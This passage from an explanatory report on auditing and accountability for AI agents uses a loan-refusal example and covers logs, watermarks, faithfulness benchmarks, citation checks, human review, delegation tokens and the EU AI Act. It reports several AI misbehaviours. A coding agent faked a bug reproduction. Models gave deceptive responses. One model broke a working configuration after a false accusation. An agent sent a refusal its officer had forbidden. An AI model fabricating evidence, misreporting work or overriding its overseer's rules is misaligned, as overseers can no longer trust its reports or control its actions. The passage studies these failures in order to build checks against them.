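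*aiAuthZ* avoids the break by including only decisions and hashes in its chain and storing the encrypted contents outside it. The system can clear the contents after a set period and record that it did so, and the chain still verifies.

Destroying every copy of the decryption key has the same effect as destroying the data. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, software derives each record's key from a key for the whole batch, so it can recreate a record's key after the lender deletes it. They say that the lender has to destroy or replace the batch key, but by their own formula, software can derive that key again from a master key. A lender that expects erasure requests would do better to give each applicant an independent random key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveal.

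### Whether storing only hashes solves the conflict

Sharif's format goes further and bans inputs and outputs from the log, allowing only their hashes. A short document can be recovered from its hash by guessing, although Sharif's claim that nobody can recover the original data is true of a long document with unpredictable contents. If a record contains the hash of "income: 31000", anyone with a laptop can hash every whole-euro income up to a million in a few seconds and find the match. Sharif himself tells organisations in the draft to look for personal data "even in hashed form". The format's tombstones may keep a hash of the erased content, which would let someone confirm a guess even after the erasure.

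Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents such guesses as long as the number stays secret. If the lender later destroys the number, nobody can link the hash to the income.

The inspector also needs the original data to check it against a hash. The electrician probably has her refusal letter, but nobody outside the lender has the full input that the model received on day 21. If the lender kept only a hash of that input, the inspector can't tell whether it included the officer's rule. Sharif allows the raw data to be stored in a separate system with its own access controls, but all the questions about retention and erasure then apply to that system.

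Storing only hashes therefore doesn't resolve the conflict, but splitting the record helps. The lender can keep the decisions, approvals, times and hashes for years and delete the encrypted contents much earlier. It then needs a rule that stops the deletion as soon as a customer complains.

### Finding the author without a log

If the log is gone, an investigator can start with copies that other parties hold, such as the mail server's records, the provider's stored responses and the applicant's letters. These show what was sent but rarely which part of the system produced it. Suppose the lender used three agents, one to read the documents, one to calculate the income and one to write the letter. The final text alone wouldn't normally reveal which agent wrote which passage.

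Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent its own watermark, which depends on a secret key. An auditor who has all the keys later moves a window along the text and calculates how well each key fits the text in the window. Where the best-fitting key changes, one agent's passage probably ends and another's begins.

The team tested this on conversations between four to six agents. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models using the text alone got at most about 32%. A statistical method that compared the text with a prototype of each agent got 73% to 77% without a watermark. The researchers also adapted two older watermarks, and the better of the two in each setting came within two to seven percentage points of the new method.

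Finding the agent that caused a failure is much harder. A second test used records of failed runs with all the agents' names removed. Depending on the procedure, the auditing software identified the responsible agent in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases with the watermark, compared with 0% to 4.17% without it. The watermark clearly helped, but the software was still wrong at least three times out of four. With the names in place, the same procedures had found the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases.

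The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong. It works by changing the probabilities inside the model. A lender that rents its model usually can't do that, so the provider would have to offer it. All the agents have to cooperate, heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal, and the researchers didn't test whether someone could forge it. Even from a perfect result, the inspector would learn only which agent wrote "€31,000", not which tax return the agent had read or whether the officer had approved the letter.

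## Checking that the work is faithful to its sources

A lender can publish the hash of its log every night and still send a customer a letter that misstates their income. The log proves what the agent read and wrote, but somebody still has to compare the two. In aviation, drug manufacture and accounting, that comparison is a fixed step before anyone relies on the result.

### Readback, second-person checks and reconciliation

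When an air traffic controller clears a flight to descend to 6,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude, and if he says 5,000, the controller corrects him. International rules require this readback for the parts of a message that affect safety, such as runways, altitudes and headings. The step in I-PASS where the incoming doctor restates the handoff works the same way. Readback catches miscommunication, but it is much less likely to catch a controller's mistake in choosing the altitude, because the controller hears the altitude he expects.

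The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires drug makers to have a second person examine every container of an ingredient weighed out for a batch. That person checks that the quality control unit released the ingredient, that the weight agrees with the batch record and that the container is properly identified. One person then adds the ingredient to the batch and another verifies it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculation of yield* (2013) also requires that if one person calculates how much of the product came out, a second person independently verify the calculation.

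When a machine does the weighing, adding or calculation, the Code of Federal Regulations requires only one person, who must check that the equipment "properly performed the operation". A lender that followed this rule would let its agent write the refusal letter and have an officer compare it with the tax return.

In reconciliation, accountants compare two records of the same events made by different parties. Suppose the lender's books show €412,000 in an account and the bank's statement shows €415,000. The accountant finds a €3,000 transfer that the lender entered on the last day of the month and the bank had not yet processed, which explains the whole difference. If €500 were still unexplained, she would look for the cause before closing the month. Reconciliation does not detect a payment to the wrong customer, because both records show the same amount.

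All these checks need a second person or a second record with its own access to the facts. If the loan agent had compared its letter with its memory store on day 21, the incomes would have matched, because the letter's figure came from there. Comparing the letter with the corrected return would have shown €31,000 in the letter and €38,000 in the return. A readback would also have revealed the error, because the electrician would have objected if the lender had written "we have your yearly income as €31,000" before deciding.

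An agent's work can be unfaithful to a document it edits, a source it cites, or its own actions. Researchers have measured each separately, and the best measurements concern edited documents.

### The round-trip test for edited documents

A tester normally needs a correct version of a document to check an edit against, and producing one for every edit in dozens of professions would be very expensive. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, that avoids this expense by giving a model an instruction and then its opposite, so the original document serves as the answer key.

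One of the documents is a non-profit's accounting ledger. The model first splits it into separate files by expense type. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Some edits, such as reordering sections, destroy information, so the model must also record the original order in a separate file.

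The researchers wrote software for each of the 52 professional domains that compares the returned document with the original by breaking it into parts and scoring each one. Comparing only the wording would be misleading, since "0.2 kg of butter" means the same as "200 g of butter", while "800 g of butter" differs by only one digit but is a serious error. In a recipe, ingredients count for 40%, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. If the ingredient list scores 90% and everything else is intact, the recipe scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2, or 96%.

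Each test chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The original documents have 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need for the task, as it might in an office. The table gives the average scores for six of the 19 models. The last column shows the final score each model would have had if every round trip had lost the same share as the first.

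| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a steady rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 0% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. These figures measure points lost on a weighted score, although Laban and colleagues describe them as a share of the document's content. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Errors are worse for the lender than deletions, because an officer may notice that a tax return is missing from a file, but a return with a changed figure looks complete.

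The researchers count a model as ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this threshold in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain where most models reached it (17 of 19). The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and 98% could be too low for a loan file if the missing 2% includes the applicant's income.

### Why the loss compounds unevenly

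Claude Opus 4.6 kept 94.2% after its first round trip. If it had kept the same share of what was left each time, it would have had about 55% (0.942¹⁰) after ten round trips, but it kept 73.1%. The loss per round trip shrank from 5.8% in the first to about 1.6% in the last.

Part of the explanation is probably that some documents lose much more than others. Imagine that 30% of documents lose 19.3% at every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average after one round trip is 94.2%, as in the test. After ten, the fragile documents have about 12% left, but the others are still perfect, so the average is 73.5%. These numbers are invented to fit the result, and the real pattern is certainly less tidy. Most sets of files also had fewer than ten different edits, so the models repeated some of them, and repeating an edit that has already ruined a table can't ruin the table further.

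The individual runs support this explanation. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least ten points. About half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had at least one critical failure within 20 interactions, and these failures accounted for 86% of the model's total loss.

Few documents are therefore close to the 73% average. A lender that finds one file perfect has learned little about the next one. A short trial is also a poor guide to performance over longer use. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

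The damage was worse in longer documents. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents with 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those with 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its score on the standard test from 71.5% to 77.8%. Splitting, merging and sorting content into categories caused more errors than local changes to the text. The lender therefore has a reason not to let an agent reorganise the electrician's whole file when it only has to add one return.

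The round-trip method can't show whether the outward edit or the return caused an error. It could also reward a model that does only part of the work, since a half-finished edit is easier to undo. To find out how often that happened, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. The models attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of steps, but in 16.7% they attempted only part of it. The scores may therefore slightly overstate what the models can do.

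### Replies, better tools and human baselines

Laban's team tested four GPT models with tools to read files, write files and run code. The models scored about six points lower on average than they did without the tools, even though an agent with editing tools can change one line without writing out the other 300 again. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

However, this harness was basic and had no special tool for replacing a single passage. GPT-5.4 wrote files directly in about half of its edits, which carries much the same risk as having no tools. The researchers say the harness was not optimised. In May 2026, after the paper attracted a lot of attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* called the benchmark a stress test and said that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That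 is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the note contains no measurements of them.

The choice of editing tool affects whether a misplaced edit is noticed. If a harness requires the agent to quote the text it is replacing, and that text isn't in the file, the edit fails with an error and the file stays unchanged. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested 640 code edits, looking only at the step where software applies the change to the file. When the file had shifted by a single line, edits that gave a line number corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that identified a function by name changed the wrong one in 12.7% of cases.

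DELEGATE-52 has no human baseline, so it can't show whether an office worker would do better over 20 edits. Two studies of Microsoft Word suggest that people are far from perfect. In *WordEval*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent systems and three people 642 editing tasks. Their software checks the document's internal structure, so typing "1." and "2." by hand doesn't count as making a numbered list. It also checks some of the content that should stay the same.

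Claude Code with Opus 5, a newer model than any in DELEGATE-52, passed 87.1% of the tasks. The three people averaged 82.8%, and Codex with GPT-5.6 passed 66.7%. On tasks that combined several edits, the people's average fell to 69.4%, while Claude Code's pass rate fell only to 84.4%.

*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested formatting in real documents from the web. When the instruction listed every change, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got everything right in 62.9% of tasks and human annotators in 50.0%. The annotators got slightly more individual settings right (85.1% against 82.3%), but they more often failed a task by missing at least one. When the instruction named only the object to fix and the rest had to be worked out from the document, the agent passed 40.7% of tasks and the annotators 34.0%.

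These results weaken the argument that the lender should simply return the work to people, but they don't refute DELEGATE-52. Both Word studies test one task at a time, mostly on formatting, and each starts from a clean document, so they don't show whether Opus 5 would still have the right income in the file after 20 rewrites. The scores of the GPT models tested in DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so the early 2026 scores probably understate what current models can do.

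A lender can also avoid much of the problem by never letting the agent rewrite an original. If the tax returns are read-only and the agent writes only to its own working file, the lender can always compare a corrupted figure with the document it came from.

### Claims and the sources they cite

An agent that writes a report instead of editing one usually cites its sources. To test whether those sources support the text, a checker first splits it into claims that can be true or false separately. Suppose a credit report cites the electrician's first tax return for this sentence: "Her income was €31,000, which is below our minimum of €35,000 and lower than the year before." The sentence contains three claims. The return supports the income figure, but it doesn't include the lender's minimum, and it covers only one year, so it can't support the comparison with the year before. The support rate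 is one in three, even though the source exists and the most important figure is correct.

Researchers then report either the share of claims that their sources support or the share of answers in which every claim has support. These two figures can differ widely. In a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that the cited sources didn't support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If each answer had five statements, randomly spread errors would have left only 17% of answers fully supported, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain answers.

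Legal research tools have the advantage of searching a curated database of real cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with over 200 legal questions. The tools still gave false information, or cited a source that didn't support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. For general research, *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which read many web pages before writing a report. Between 40% and 80% of their citations were accurate, depending on the system.

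All these figures come from products of 2024 and 2025, and later products may well do better. The figures also measure different things, so they don't show that lawyers get better tools than doctors. In all three fields, though, a reader who trusted a citation just because it was there would often have been wrong.

A supported claim can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that research on citations usually takes the source as given. A test that does the same would pass "her income was €31,000", because the first return does give that figure. To catch the error, the checker would also have to know that a newer return exists. The hospital equivalent would be accurately quoting yesterday's blood test after today's result has arrived. The lender therefore needs to check that the source is the newest version and covers the right person and period.

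### Invented cases in court filings

Some citations fail a much simpler test because the source doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to check whether a case was real, but he asked ChatGPT, the same system that had produced the error, and it answered that the case was real. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

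Courts have continued to receive filings that cite invented cases. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions involving invented material. This number can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, and courts don't catch every invented case.

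Software can detect an invented case in a legal brief quite reliably by looking it up in a database. It is harder to detect a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for, because somebody has to read the case. A law firm that installs only the lookup could become less careful, since every citation that reaches the partner now leads to a real judgment.

### An agent's report of its own work

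At the end of a session, an agent usually reports what it has done. The loan agent might report that it filed the corrected return, recalculated the income and informed the applicant. The harness can check each claim against the log, which should contain a tool call that saved the return, a calculation that used the figure from that return, and an email that the mail server accepted. If the log has no matching call, the lender has to find out whether the agent did the work.

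This comparison is more reliable than asking the agent for evidence, because an agent can fabricate the evidence too. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a video in which the coding agent Codex appeared to reproduce a software bug. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to make it appear. The video accurately recorded what was on the screen, but it wasn't evidence about the real program. One anecdote can't show how often this happens.

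When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in typical ChatGPT traffic were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor o3. This category includes more than false reports of completed work. In a separate test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

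The improvement is large, but a lender whose agents write 1,000 responses a day would still get about 21 deceptive ones at a rate of 2.1%. The figures also come from a company reporting on its own products, and they can't be applied to the models of 2026, which work for longer and make far more tool calls between reports.

Evidence also has to be collected at the right time. In one task from *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an agent had to repair a spreadsheet formula and document the file before and after the repair. Claude Code edited the spreadsheet before it had finished documenting the original errors, so the evidence no longer matched the file, and it scored 0.45. The paper's own harness listed the missing evidence as an open requirement, collected it before the change, and checked the full series of nine screenshots at the end. It scored 0.87. The researchers chose this example to illustrate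 their system, so it is better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how much it helps on average.

For the loan agent, the same idea would mean saving a copy of the file before each change. An officer could then compare the two versions without relying on the agent's description of the change.

### Deterministic tests

A deterministic test is a program that applies fixed rules and gives the same result for the same input. It might check that the income in a letter equals the income on the newest return, or that the agent changed nothing in the file except the field it was supposed to update. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for complex work with documents, uses deterministic tests to check the document's structure, find required keywords and confirm that protected parts are unchanged.

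To evaluate the tests, a doctoral student inspected 128 of their decisions and agreed with 122, or about 95%. In the other six, the software had wrongly passed three documents and wrongly failed three. With so few cases and a single auditor, the true agreement could easily be several points higher or lower.

A test can also run before the agent acts. Althoubi's program checks each command an agent proposes and catches 95.8% of the invalid ones, but it also rejects 10.0% of the valid ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If 2% of 1,000 commands are invalid, the program catches 19 of the 20 invalid commands and rejects 98 valid ones, so about five out of six rejected commands are valid. If the agent can try again, each wrong rejection delays it by a few seconds.

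A false alarm sent back to the agent can lead it to break correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how 14 models respond when wrongly accused of a mistake. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the constraints it had found, then deleted a setting anyway and took a web service off its encrypted connection. Agents were about seven percentage points less likely to use evidence to resist a false accusation about work they had just completed and verified than about work they had inherited. A checker that wrongly tells the loan agent "the income is incorrect" might therefore cause the error it was meant to prevent. It would be safer for the checker to state the two figures and the documents they came from, and to hold the letter until somebody has looked at both.

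### A second model as judge

A language model can judge things that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a letter explains a refusal fairly. It is also easy to set up, so many developers use one. Laban and colleagues compared this approach with their own scoring software on 9,851 returned documents. GPT-5.4 rated how closely each returned version matched the original in meaning. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.634 with the software's scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order.

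Many of these cases were easy because the returned document was obviously too short or too long. Among documents of roughly the right length, the correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the judge captured about 22% of the variation in the software's scores. The paper's statement that generic methods capture at most 25% applies only to these harder cases, since GPT-5.4 captured about 40% on the full sample. Older methods that compare wording or general meaning did worse in both groups.

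The judge tended to overrate documents that looked much like the original but contained errors with serious consequences. The best models cause this kind of damage.

The comparison assumes that the researchers' software is right. They tested it by deleting parts of documents and checking that the score fell in proportion. But giving 40% of a recipe's score to the ingredients is a choice, and a judge with other priorities would get a lower correlation without being wrong. The result still shows that a general question such as "do these documents mean the same?" is a poor substitute for a precise one.

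Narrower questions seem to work better. In an earlier version of the medical study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether a source supported a particular statement. The two results use different measures, so they can't be compared exactly. A lender would still do well to ask its judge model "Does this return give a yearly income of €31,000?" rather than "Is this letter accurate?".

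The judge also needs its own access to the documents. If it receives only the agent's summary, it can't find errors that were already in the summary. Using a model from a different company as the judge helps with some errors, because the two models are less likely to misread a figure in the same way. But it doesn't help if both models receive the old tax return, because both will then report €31,000.

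### Human reviewers

The drug rules depend on the second person actually checking. There is good evidence that people often rely on the answer an AI gives them. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

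| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestion was right. It helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group was then wrong more than half the time. These were specialists who knew that researchers were studying their work. A credit officer with 60 refusals to approve in a morning has less time for each and perhaps less reason to be suspicious, though comparing two incomes is much easier than reading a mammogram.

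Review also gets harder as AI improves. An officer who keeps finding errors in one letter out of five stays alert, but if only one in 500 contains an error, she may go weeks without seeing one and gradually start approving letters without really checking them.

The lender can find out whether this has happened by planting errors, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto the screens of staff who examine luggage. Over a month, the lender could add 40 letters, each with a wrong figure, to the officers' queue and block them from being sent. If the officers catch 30, their detection rate is about 75%, which the lender can compare with its software's rate.

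The order in which the officer sees the documents probably matters more than telling her to be careful. When Ding and colleagues had people verify the tasks in *WordInferBench*, the annotators completed each edit before seeing the reference answer, so it couldn't influence them. The lender could do the same for the one figure that decides a refusal. Before showing the officer the letter, the harness opens the folder with both tax returns and prompts her to enter the applicant's current income. If she types €38,000 and the letter gives €31,000, the harness holds the letter back.

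## Who authorised an action and who answers for it

If the wrong refusal letter goes out despite every check, somebody has to answer to the electrician. The law requires airlines, drug factories and banks to name a responsible person before anything goes wrong.

### The named person in aviation, drug manufacture and banking

An American airline must have an accountable executive. This person has final authority over the airline's operations, controls their funding and staffing, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety, according to LegalFix's copy of the federal rule, *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel*. The executive signs the airline's safety policy and must order changes when safety falls short. The airline must also identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules. If the airline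 breaks these rules, the FAA can fine it or, in serious cases, revoke its certificate. The rules set no separate penalty for the executive.

In the EU, no batch of medicine may go on sale until a Qualified Person has certified it. The Qualified Person is usually a pharmacist, chemist or biologist with practical experience in drug manufacture, and the manufacturer must always have one available. For each batch, she signs a register to confirm that the factory made and checked it as the law and the product's licence require. She can rely on colleagues for the tests and most of the checks, but she can't delegate the certification. If she neglects her duties, she can face disciplinary proceedings, and EU countries may suspend her as soon as these begin.

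In the UK, regulators approve a bank's senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those parts, the regulator can fine or ban the manager only if it shows that they didn't take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. A supplier had built and run the platform, but the regulator fined Abarca because he hadn't made sure that the bank properly checked whether the supplier was ready. A manager at a lender could similarly be asked whether the lender properly checked the company that supplies its AI model.

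All these people have some power to prevent the failures they answer for. The credit officer in the loan case has much less. She can stop a letter only if the harness shows it to her, and she didn't choose the model or decide how the agent stores her instructions. She can reasonably answer for a refusal she approved. The lender needs someone more senior to answer for the system itself, with control of its budget and the power to switch it off.

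### From the credit officer to the database

A delegation chain is the sequence from the person who gave authority, through agents and tools, to the action taken. Suppose that on day 21 the loan agent leaves the reading of documents to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for one task. The chain behind the figure of €31,000 then looks like this:

1. The applicant asks for a loan and lets the lender use her documents to decide.
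2. The credit officer gives the file to the loan agent, with her rule about refusals.
3. The loan agent tells the sub-agent to find the yearly income.
4. The sub-agent calls a search tool.
5. The tool logs in to the document database and gets the older tax return.

Many companies let their tools log in through a service account, which is assigned to software rather than a person. If all the lender's agents share one, the database log for day 21 might show only that "loan-service" read a tax return at 14:02. The entry would look the same if another officer's agent had opened the file, or an engineer who knew the password, so the inspector can't trace it to the credit officer. A shared account also needs enough access for everyone who uses it, so the sub-agent could probably read every applicant's tax return, although it needs only one person's.

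Giving the agent the officer's own login causes the opposite problem, because the agent then disappears from the log. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that systems often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them. The inspector would see the officer recorded as reading the old return at 14:02, even if the agent had read it.

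OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, for example when a calendar app reads a traveller's flight bookings. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and the app contacts the service directly. The loan agent works while the officer is away, and its request passes through a sub-agent and a tool. Developers who use OAuth unchanged therefore tend to let the agent impersonate the user or give it a permanent key with broad access.

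### How a delegation token works

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to keep both the person and the agent visible. It uses tokens, which in this context are small signed files that a program shows to prove who it is or what it may do. In the loan case, it would work as follows:

1. The credit officer logs in with an identity provider, such as the service that already handles staff logins. It issues an ID token that says who she is.
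2. She registers the loan agent with the same provider, which issues an agent-ID token. This contains a unique identifier and can also describe what the agent is able to do.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for instance by their hashes. It sets out what the agent may do for her and when the permission ends.
4. The agent shows its tokens to the database. The database checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permitted scope before it allows access, and it can log both the officer and the agent.

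The officer's token might let the agent read the electrician's file and send her emails until day 30, but not send a refusal without a new approval. South's white paper describes CIBA, a standard for requesting such approvals. The officer gets a request on her own device, and the agent carries on with other work while it waits. The request can include details of the proposed action, which matters here because she would not know from a message such as "Allow loan agent to continue?" that she was refusing a loan.

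Somebody also has to turn the officer's instructions into permissions that software can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate a sentence like "don't touch anything confidential" once into fixed rules about files, databases and tools, for the officer to correct and approve. They don't consider a model reliable enough to interpret the sentence each time it acts. Ordinary software then enforces the approved rules, even if somebody tricks the agent.

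The paper proposes this design but doesn't measure how well it works, and it lists several weaknesses. The officer may have to sign in separately for each service, and she could overlook a mistake in the translated rules. The identity provider can see which services the agent visits. If the harness asks her to approve too many things, she may start agreeing without reading. Nian and colleagues add that a token covers only the moment of authorisation, so it provides little evidence of what the agent did afterwards.

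Sub-agents make tokens harder to use. A common token format has an "act" (actor) field that can record that the loan agent acts for the officer. Developers can nest these fields to record a longer chain, but under the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, a service must ignore the earlier actors when it decides on access, because they are included only for information. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that outsiders can verify cryptographically.

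*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would require a service to check the whole chain of delegation and would forbid agents from passing on more authority than they have. The loan agent could then let the sub-agent read the tax returns for ten minutes, but couldn't give it access to another applicant's file.

### Identifiers for agents

A token requires a reliable way to identify the agent using it. "The loan agent" is too vague, because the lender may run hundreds of sessions at once. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare the problem with aviation, where each Boeing 747 has a tail number that can be used to look up its maintenance history. They propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID can also contain or link to information such as test results, past incidents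 and the instance that started this one. With that last link, an inspector who had the sub-agent's ID could find the loan agent.

The electrician's file runs over several sessions, so it would involve several IDs. The lender would still need a case number to connect them.

An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing one and attributing it to a trusted company, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Signatures and encrypted connections help against all three, but the paper notes that attackers can also steal IDs. An intruder with the loan agent's credentials would leave entries that look like the agent's own.

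In practice, agents often have much weaker identities. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, has allowed any program to register with a server and receive credentials automatically. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a real developer or company. Microsoft, Okta and other suppliers now sell identity systems for agents, but in 2025 these systems had only limited compatibility with each other.

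Government guidance is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues set out a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They list existing standards that might suit agents, including OAuth, and ask the public how an agent could prove its authority and how a company could tie the agent's actions to a human authorisation. The project would start with agents inside a company and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources.

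The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, offers a summary of them but still lists the project as soliciting comments. A lender that needs an agent next month can't wait for the result, but it can at least stop using shared accounts, since NIST says that many of the weaknesses in agent systems have troubled identity management for decades.

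### Permission to act and the cause of the outcome

A perfect set of tokens would show that the credit officer allowed the loan agent to read the file, but not why the letter had the wrong income. Nian and colleagues distinguish who was permitted to act from who caused the outcome, and they consider the second question largely unsolved when several agents work together.

The electrician's letter had at least three causes. The memory search retrieved the old tax return, the summary of day 10 may have omitted the officer's rule, and the harness let the agent send a refusal without an approval on file. If any one of these had been different, the letter would probably not have gone out on day 21. The engineer who set up the search therefore helped cause the refusal, although he never touched the electrician's file and isn't in the delegation chain. The officer is in the chain from the start,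 but she had forbidden what the agent did.

The two questions lead to different remedies. If the agent had no permission, the lender should correct the permissions. If it had permission but used the wrong document, tighter permissions won't help, because it would still be allowed to read tax returns. When several components contribute to a result, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph in which an arrow shows that one component's output influenced another's action. Drawing that graph requires the kind of trace described earlier, and often an experiment.

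### Attribution completeness for four actions

Nian and colleagues measure how well a log preserves delegation chains. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log contains the full chain, from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it:

attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose an inspector looks at four actions from day 21. The officer counts as the starting point because she gave the agent the job.

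| Action | True chain | Chain in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tax return | Search tool, sub-agent, loan agent, officer | Search tool |
| Look up the minimum income | Rules tool, loan agent, officer | Complete |
| Draft the letter | Loan agent, officer | Complete |
| Send the letter | Mail tool, loan agent, officer | Mail tool, loan agent |

Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 50%. Attribution chain depth, the average number of links recovered per chain, is (1 + 3 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. The true chains average three links, so about a third of the links are missing.

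The recovered chain starts with the tool or agent that carried out the action and stops at the first gap. If the database had also logged a case number that leads to the officer, the depth for the tax return would still be 1, because nobody could tell which agent had requested the return. If the lender replaced its shared service account with delegation tokens that named every link, the chain for the tax return would be complete, which would raise attribution completeness to 75% and the average depth to 2.75.

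The last row shows a limit of attribution completeness. If the log also linked the letter to the officer, the measure could reach 100%, but she would appear responsible for a refusal she had forbidden. The log therefore needs a separate entry for what she approved.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Even a complete chain doesn't decide who is legally responsible. For high-risk systems such as the loan agent, the AI Act divides the duties between provider and deployer. The main rules on control are these:

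| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it |
| 25 | Anyone who rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a high-risk purpose | Take over the provider's duties |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell people that it helps to decide about them |

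Under Article 25, a company can unexpectedly become the provider of an AI system it bought. If the lender buys a general office assistant that its supplier never meant for credit decisions and uses it to assess loan applications, the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet the design duties in Article 14. The original supplier normally has to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

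Under Article 26, the people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training and authority. This resembles the drug rules, but the Act doesn't require one of these people to sign each decision. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification. The lender could therefore comply without anyone approving the decision to refuse the electrician, as long as someone suitable can supervise the agent and step in.

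A company that breaks these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, which goes to the state. The Act gives the electrician a right to an explanation of the decision and lets her complain to an authority, but it gives her no compensation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in early 2025 the EU abandoned a separate planned directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Like the logging duties, the duties for credit assessment don't apply until December 2027.

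### The Product Liability Directive

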